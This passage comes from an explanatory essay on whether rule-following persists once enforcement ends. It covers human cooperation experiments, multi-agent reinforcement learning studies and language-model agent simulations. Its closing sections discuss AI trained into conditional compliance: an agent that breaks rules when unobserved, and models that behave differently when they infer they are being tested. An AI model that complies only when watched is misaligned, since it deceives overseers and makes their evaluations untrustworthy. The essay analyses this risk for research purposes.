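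Reward learning could also explain some of the partner effect. When a player cooperates, a cooperative partner raises the player's payoff from 12 to 40, which raises the cached value of cooperating. When a player defects, the same partner raises the payoff from 35 to 60, which raises the cached value of defecting. Separate figures for players who had cooperated and players who had defected would help to distinguish reward learning from reciprocity.

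### How fines hide who is cooperative

The early games showed the opposite pattern. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2019), in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, reanalyzed the same experiment and included the games in which people were still learning what the others were like. In games with a fine, cooperation was 38% if the previous game also had a fine and 54% if it did not.

One argument is that fines change what a person can learn from a partner's behavior. Suppose a player thinks a cooperative group and an uncooperative one are equally likely. In the cooperative group, 30% of people cooperate without a fine and 90% with one. In the uncooperative group, the figures are 10% and 40%. By Bayes' rule, if the partner cooperates in one game, the player's probability that the group is cooperative rises from 50% to 75% without a fine, and to about 69% with one. If the partner doesn't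 cooperate, it falls to about 44% without a fine, and to about 14% with one.

| What the partner did | No fine in that game | Fine in that game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 75% | 69% |
| Defected | 44% | 14% |

Cooperation under a fine is weaker evidence of good will, because the partner may only have wanted to avoid the fine. Defection despite a fine is stronger evidence that good will is lacking. In this example, the fine speeds up learning in both kinds of group. If the group is uncooperative, the player's average estimate of the chance that it is cooperative is 47% after one game without a fine and 36% with one. If the group is cooperative, the average is 53% without a fine and 64% with one. Fines slow learning when they make nearly everyone cooperate in either kind of group, because a partner's cooperation is then almost no evidence of which kind the player is in.

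The behavior matched this ordering. Each of a player's last five partners who cooperated without a fine raised the player's chance of cooperating by about 10 percentage points, compared with a partner who defected without one. Cooperation under a fine raised it by about 5 points, and defection despite a fine lowered it by about 3.

When this learning is taken into account, a direct effect of past fines reappears. In one analysis, a fine in the previous game added about 5 points. When Galbiati and colleagues allowed for longer-lasting influences from earlier games, the estimate was 4.4 points and no longer statistically reliable. With 46 people in three sessions, the study is too small to show whether fines have a small lasting effect of their own.

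In the pasture, this applies to an agent that watches its neighbors. While the warden is on duty, everyone stays out, so the agent cannot tell which of them respect the rule. When the warden leaves, it has to guess. If it cares about keeping the rule only as long as others do, its guess may determine whether it goes in.

### Sanctions and rewards after withdrawal

Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared temporary punishments and rewards, each in monetary and non-monetary forms, in a game where group members contribute to a shared fund. While the incentives lasted, monetary sanctions produced the highest contributions. After the incentives ended, contributions did not immediately fall to the level of groups that had never had them, but rewards had much more lasting effects than sanctions.

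A learner with cached values should show the opposite. When an experimenter stops rewarding contributions, each contribution brings less than the learner expects, and the estimate falls. When the experimenter stops punishing low contributions, a generous contributor notices no difference, like the agent outside the pasture. Lefebvre and Stenger interpret their result as delayed reciprocity, in which people go on repaying a group that has rewarded them. People who plan and know that both kinds of incentive have ended could respond this way.

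### What repeated anonymity does to generosity

In daily life, people respond to generosity with thanks and to its absence with disapproval. If cached values from those encounters explain generosity in the laboratory, that generosity should fade as people get used to a place where nobody responds. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues tested this in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* (2018) by inviting the same people to the laboratory twice. Each time, participants decided how much of a windfall to share with anonymous strangers and then, in private, how much of their earnings to give to charity. They shared and donated less at the second visit.

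*Longitudinal Evidence that Experience with Anonymous Interactions Reduces Intuitive Cooperation* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that cooperation declined only in tasks where it could not serve a person's own interests. People cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating might benefit them. If they had simply become more careless or tired of the tasks, cooperation might have declined there too.

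This looks like shallow persistence in people who chose freely and experienced the lack of consequences for themselves. But two visits are a short extinction test, and many people were still giving at the second. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, an account of the study by one of the researchers, leaves open whether those people cared more about generosity or just learned more slowly. It also raises the possibility that people gave less at the second visit because they thought harder about the decision, in which case their stored values need not have changed.

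Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) found similar results in a longer series of tests. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, they repeated one experiment with the same people at several points in time. Concern for others explained many decisions in the first wave, but pure selfishness could explain most decisions in the last. The people who made the same choices every time were mainly those who had been selfish from the start.

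Slow unlearning would produce this decline, but Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may have begun by trying to please the experimenters and later stopped trying. Or they may have felt that their earlier generosity entitled them to be selfish, which psychologists call moral self-licensing. People who do this can value the norm all along, so a decline with experience doesn't prove that they never internalized it.

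People may also unlearn a habit only in the laboratory. Rats that had stopped pressing a lever in one box still pressed it in another, and people who have become selfish in an anonymous experiment may keep tipping waiters. If so, the habit has survived where other people still respond to it.

### Does haste make people generous?

The social heuristics hypothesis holds that people carry social habits that usually benefit them into situations where those habits don't help. According to the hypothesis, these habits work quickly and automatically, while people who deliberate realize that they would earn more by being selfish. It therefore predicts that people cooperate more when they have to decide in a hurry, and much of the early evidence for it came from experiments with time limits.

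Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, describe a serious problem with that evidence. In the best-known experiments, many participants missed the time limit, and the effect appeared only when researchers excluded them. Excluding them can create a difference where none exists, because slow deciders may be less cooperative to begin with, but including them dilutes any real effect, since they did not decide under pressure. Peysakhovich and Rand list three studies that found no effect of rushing or distracting people. The improved tests by Isler and colleagues, however, supported the hypothesis.

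Other work suggests that the amount of time pressure matters. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, extreme time pressure made people more selfish. The paper argues that a person first has to notice that an unfamiliar game resembles an everyday situation, which itself takes some effort. On that view, people with no time to make the connection fall back on self-interest instead of their everyday habits.

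Fast responses also change with experience, which suggests that people learn and relearn the intuitions behind them. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* found no effect of time pressure once people played repeatedly with the same partner. It cites a study in which people surrounded by defectors gradually came to defect intuitively, while those among cooperators became more inclined to cooperate.

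Even a reliable effect of time pressure would be weak evidence of what is stored, because a cached value and a value-free habit both allow quick choices. A changed reward function might too, if the person finds giving immediately attractive. In Melnikoff and Kurdi's experiments, automatic preferences adjusted to new information, which is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of model-free learning.

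### Fines that weaken the motive to comply

After enforcement ends, compliance might be lower than it was before enforcement began. In Outlook Business' *Discounting Goodwill*, Samuel Bowles of the Santa Fe Institute explains how incentives could keep people from acquiring concern for others. People tend to adopt the behavior they think is common, along with the motives behind it. When an incentive is in place, they may see a generous act as a response to the incentive, and so come to think generosity is rare.

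Suppose grazing is worth 1 to an agent, but it dislikes trespassing enough to subtract 2. Entering the pasture is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent stays out even before any warden arrives. If years of fines lead it to see the fine as the price of entering, and its dislike shrinks to 0.5, entering will be worth 0.5 after the warden leaves. The agent will then break a rule that it used to keep without enforcement. Economists call this the crowding out of motives.

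*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* found little sign that fines crowded out people's own motivation to cooperate while the fines were in force. The fines were too small to make cooperation the more profitable choice, yet they still increased it, possibly because a fine draws attention to misbehavior. But a fine can raise compliance while it applies and still weaken the underlying motive, so behavior after the fines end is better evidence. In Lefebvre and Stenger's game, contributions stayed above the baseline for a time after the sanctions ended, which is hard to reconcile with strong crowding out.

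The early games in the experiment by Galbiati and colleagues look more like crowding out, since people cooperated less if they had played under a fine before. But the drop was large only in games with another fine in force, from 54% to 38%. In games without one, cooperation hardly changed, from 25% to 23%. If fines had weakened people's own reasons to cooperate, the loss should have been easiest to see in these games, where those reasons were all that was left.

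## What artificial agents do when sanctions are withdrawn

People bring a lifetime of learned norms to an experiment, so it is hard to tell what a few rounds of fines have added. Artificial agents can start with no norms, and their designers know exactly what rewards them. Several research groups have trained populations of these agents to follow rules by having them punish one another.

### Agents that punish one another

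In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 neural-network agents to gather berries on a small grid, with eight agents on the grid at a time. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Each agent could also fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

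In some populations, a taboo covered the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different color, and whoever hit that agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In other populations, the taboo also covered one harmless berry. The researchers call this added prohibition a "silly rule".

The agents received no reward for compliance itself. They learned first to stop shooting unmarked agents, then to shoot marked ones, and only then to avoid the taboo berries. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the poison took effect so long after they ate it. Populations with a "silly rule", which also made a harmless berry taboo, spent less time poisoned than those whose taboo covered only the poisonous one. Late in training they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their taboo covered twice as many kinds.

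The reward for punishing seems to matter a great deal. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), five agents with deep Q-networks played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could punish after each round. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. When an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3, the populations learned neither to punish nor to cooperate. When it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, all the populations came to cooperate.

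*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) let the group decide what deserved punishment. Each agent trained a classifier on a public record of all sanctions to predict whether the group would punish what the agent saw. The agent received a built-in reward for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing at other times. Again, agents received no direct reward for complying. In one of the games, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent did best by eating apples while others cleaned. Agents with the classifier settled on one kind of pollution and collected more reward than agents without it, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished.

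### Rare punishment is not withdrawn punishment

None of these experiments withdrew enforcement. In the first two, punishment became less frequent as agents learned to comply, but an agent that broke the rule was still likely to be punished.

The same is true of Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. Their agents initially punish every act that they classify as defection, and punish less often if punishment has failed to reduce it. The researchers also analyze a game in which five players each keep 1 unit or put it into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its own unit. If each of the other four players fines a defector δ, every learning step pushes a player toward contributing in proportion to

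0.6 − 1 + 4δ

The push is 2.4 with the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used, and −0.4 without a fine. By this analysis, players would stop contributing after the fines ended, but would unlearn the rule at one-sixth the speed they learned it. Tang and colleagues left the fines in place throughout their experiments, so they did not observe this.

In two of the experiments, enforcement may have lapsed by itself. After about the 750th of 2,000 episodes, some of Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations went through small cycles in which defection increased when punishment was rare, and punishment then increased again. This suggests that cooperation did not last long once the threat weakened, but the threat never disappeared. The agents made 20% of their punishment decisions at random, so even one that had learned never to punish would have punished cooperators and defectors alike a tenth of the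 time.

Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once agents had suppressed an act, the classifier may have seen no more examples of it and forgotten that the group disapproved. The agents would then have stopped punishing the act, and it would have returned. The researchers could not confirm this, and the classifier might instead have learned to recommend punishing cooperators.

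### Agents that infer the rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that comply without any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of rules, infers those rules from what the others do, and plans with them. The designers gave it a built-in cost, C, for violating a rule that it believes to exist. If a pasture agent of this kind assigns probability P to the rule against entering, it values entering at

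1 − P × C

With C at 5, the agent enters once P falls below 0.2. The warden's departure changes neither P nor C, but neighbors who start grazing would lower P and so could lead the agent to enter.

One of these agents, after watching three experienced agents, became confident of most of their five rules within 300 steps, whereas model-free agents had needed millions. But by the end, only 32% of the rules it had accepted were among those five. Some of the others overlapped with the real rules, and some described situations that the experienced agents never got into for other reasons. Similarly, if older agents still stay out of the pasture because of outdated values, a newcomer may wrongly infer that a rule is in force and follow it without ever having met the warden.

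Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced the agents one by one over three generations. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations, such as cleaning the river, disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied only to agents in a certain role, so a newcomer had few examples to learn from. The agents also drew a new set of rules to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned an obligation before fulfilling it.

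Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it. Ending sanctions removes both, but an experiment with agents that already want to comply can show only the effect of losing the evidence.

### An experiment that would measure extinction

None of these five studies trained agents under sanctions, removed the sanctions, and then counted violations. The LoCA experiments changed a reward after training but involved no punishment.

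Köster and colleagues' berry game would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could train populations with both taboos until the agents rarely ate a forbidden berry, then make several copies of each population. One copy would continue unchanged. In a second, the beams would stop working but training would continue. The difference in taboo berries eaten between these two copies would measure extinction. A third copy would have no beams and no further training. Because the agents have a short-term memory that can alter their behavior within an episode, this copy would show how much of the change came from memory.

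As in any test of persistence, the researcher should count unpunished violations as well as time, and vary the size of the penalty separately from the length of compliance. In experiments on animals and people, each test inevitably changes the subject for the next one. Copying also avoids this problem, because a fresh copy of the same agent could take each of the five tests described earlier.

Compliance might fade slowly in this game. Berries regrow quickly and 22 other kinds are allowed, so an agent that eats a formerly forbidden berry saves only the walk to the next allowed one. This small gain produces a small prediction error, as with the animal that saved only the effort of a jump. If the agents did start eating the poisonous berry again, they would probably not relearn to avoid it, since populations without a taboo never learned to.

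### Language-model agents after the officers leave

A language-model agent reads a written description of its situation and writes what it will do next. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier studies of enforcement among such agents and found none that tested compliance after withdrawing enforcement partway through. The paper's own simulation does remove the enforcers, but it is a weak test of persistence.

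Each scenario was run five times with each of four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), all much weaker than today's best. Eight agents were at a café when a fire broke out, and the quickest way to safety required breaking traffic rules. In one scenario, two officers stood along the route and told agents to hold back. GPT-4o agents obeyed 94% of the time at the supervised intersections. They broke a rule at 5% of opportunities when within three squares of an officer and at 65% when more than twelve squares away.

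By the next morning, the fire and the officers were gone. Commuters broke traffic rules at 4% to 9% of opportunities, compared with 3% to 8% in a scenario that never had officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers had no lasting effect, but elsewhere in the paper they say deterrence persists after enforcement ends.

This test could hardly have detected a lasting effect. Without a fire, the agents had little reason to break the rules. Their instructions also required them to comply whenever a violation's justification score fell below a set threshold. That score depended only on the current situation, so remembering the officers would not have changed the agents' behavior.

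Another of their scenarios could be a better test if the days were swapped. Two agents were 15 minutes late for a meeting and saw others jaywalk. No officer was present on the first day, and on the second an officer stood by without giving instructions. GPT-4o agents without the special decision rules jaywalked 58% of the time on the first day and 42% on the second. If the officer were present only on the first day, the agents would still be late on both days. If they then jaywalked less on the second day than the 58% for agents that had never seen an officer, that would suggest that the officer's influence had persisted.

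### Cooperation in a new setting

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether playing alongside generous players has a lasting effect. They ran 108 public goods games with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each game had ten players, of which zero, one or two were programs that always contributed everything. Without these programs, contributions typically started at about 55% and declined. In the statistical model's reference condition, they fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one program almost stopped the decline, and adding two reversed it.

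After ten rounds, each language-model agent played once more with nine strangers. Agents from groups with generous players did not contribute significantly more than the rest. Contributions differed more by model. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini much more and GPT-4.1 very little. GPT-4.1 contributed more if it had played with two generous players and everyone's contributions had been public, but with so many combinations to compare, this result could be due to chance.

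Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had not internalized cooperation. People in *Habits of Virtue* did stay more generous after playing with cooperative partners, but in that experiment retaliation had reduced the payoff from defecting. No player in Hu and colleagues' experiment could punish another, so the result concerns the loss of good examples, not the end of sanctions. The agents also kept only a short summary of their earlier beliefs for the final round, so an agent that had learned something useful from the first ten rounds may have lost most of the record.

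Behavior alone may not reveal why a group cooperates. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) propose privately asking each agent what others typically contribute and what is socially acceptable. They had 12 agents play 20 rounds in groups of four, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models. The agents' answers became more alike over time, though they agreed more on what others did than on what was acceptable. In three of the four models, the gap between what an agent contributed and what it called acceptable helped predict how it would change its next contribution.

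The researchers then replaced four agents with others that had lower standards. Newcomers introduced after round 20 nearly adopted the group's standard within five rounds, but when the replacement took place after round 10, some of the difference remained.

If agents in a withdrawal experiment continued to contribute after fines ended, their answers to these questions might show whether they still thought others would contribute and whether they still considered contributing right. The experimenter would have to add a third question about whether they expected a fine. In this study, asking the questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 units out of 10, partly because the agents saw their own answers in later rounds, so the experimenter would also need a comparison group that never received the questions. Muralidharan and colleagues also warn that the answers are responses to a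 prompt and not direct evidence of the model's internal representations.

### When the weights no longer change

Developers usually fix a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it, so its learning rate in deployment is 0. If each morning begins a new conversation with the same text, a pasture agent of this kind that enters on 1.8% of mornings when training ends will still enter at that rate after a thousand unfined entries. It does not update on prediction errors, and its training does not decay with time.

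The model's behavior can still change through its context, the text it reads before acting. If the context includes a report that the warden has left, or a record of several entries that drew no fine, the model may enter at once, as a planner would. The change lasts only as long as the model can read that text. In a new conversation it starts again from its training, unless it can read saved notes or a summary. Hu and colleagues explain their result this way, saying that the generous players served as examples in the context and lost their influence when the context was gone.

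For such an agent, persistence depends on how training generalizes to situations it did not include. A model that learned to stay out at watched gates may also stay out at unwatched ones, or it may treat them as different, much as rats withheld a punished act in one box and resumed it in another. Which of these it does will change only with new text or new training, not with the passage of time.

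Developers retrain models, often with records from deployment, which makes extinction in the ordinary sense possible again. Extinction then depends on whether those records include violations and whether the new training still penalizes them.

### A norm taught as a price

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) that reward-based training does not reliably produce an agent that complies even when no one is watching.

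A reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain outweighs. If the fine for entering is 5 and the grass inside is worth 6, an agent gains 1 by entering, even when the warden is at the gate to fine it. Someone who keeps a secret because of a norm, by contrast, does not weigh what they could gain by telling it. Baum and colleagues say that the same limitation applies to a method that treats harmlessness as a constraint, because the method enforces the constraint with a penalty that it raises or lowers until the constraint holds on average.

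Second, training penalizes only detected violations. The table compares an agent that never enters the pasture with a conditional complier, which enters only when nobody would notice. A morning is "scored" if its record feeds back into training.

| Morning | Reward for never entering | Reward for the conditional complier | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, and an entry would be noticed | 0 | 0 | None |
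| Scored, but an entry would be missed | 0 | 1 | Favors the conditional complier |
| Not scored | 0 | 1, but training never counts it | None |

If the warden would miss an entry on one scored morning in ten, the conditional complier earns 0.1 more per scored morning on average. With grass worth 10, it would earn 1 more. Baum and colleagues use "goal pressure" to mean the strength of the reward for completing a task. Greater goal pressure makes training favor conditional compliance more strongly when only an unnoticed violation would complete the task.

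They claim that, where violations would go unnoticed, the training records cannot distinguish full compliance from conditional compliance. They make no claim about which policy a particular training run will produce, so the kind of persistence found in simple learners remains possible.

### When the learner cannot tell whether it is watched

An agent can comply only when violations are fined if it can distinguish those mornings from the others. If all mornings look the same, it learns a single value for entering. When entering earns 1 and draws a fine of 5 nine times out of ten, that value is 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the agent stays out even when nobody would notice. An occasional missed violation raises the estimate slightly but cannot teach the agent to enter selectively.

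A weak clue would not be enough either, because entering pays only if the chance of a fine is below 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An agent that starts from odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a fine would need a clue at least 36 times as likely on an unwatched morning as on a watched one. Baum and colleagues expect that deployed agents will often have good information about whether anyone is watching, and they cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they inferred that they were being tested. How far their argument applies to a given agent depends on how good that information is.

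An agent that learned to stay out on watched mornings may also stay out on unscored ones, even if it can tell them apart. Training does not push it toward either entering or staying out on unscored mornings, so nothing required it to treat them differently. With its weights fixed, it could keep staying out indefinitely, and an observer might mistake this for an internalized norm.

Whether a large gain outweighs the penalty also depends on how the agent chooses. Baum and colleagues assume that it weighs gains against penalties, as a planner does. A Q-learner or a purely habitual agent would not respond to being told of a larger gain. Language-model agents read about the stakes before they act, so the prospect of a large gain probably influences them more than it would a Q-learner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents avoid the problem of unnoticed violations because their built-in penalty applies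 whether or not anyone is watching, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

Baum and colleagues also argue that no behavioral test can show how a model acts when unobserved, because the model may recognize the test. This is strictly true only if the model recognizes every test. If a conditional complier had an independent one-half chance of recognizing each test, and broke the rule whenever it failed to, it would pass ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Ten passes would then be good evidence against conditional compliance. But nobody knows the recognition rate, and the chances may not be independent, because the tests may share a feature that lets the model recognize all of them.

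For norms that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues recommend making the violation impossible, as by locking the pasture gate, instead of relying on the agent's choice. The lock works whatever the agent has learned, but an agent trained only with the gate locked has never been fined for entering, so it has no learned reason to stay out if someone later leaves the gate open. For other norms, developers can reduce goal pressure, for example by rewarding an honest report that a task cannot be done.
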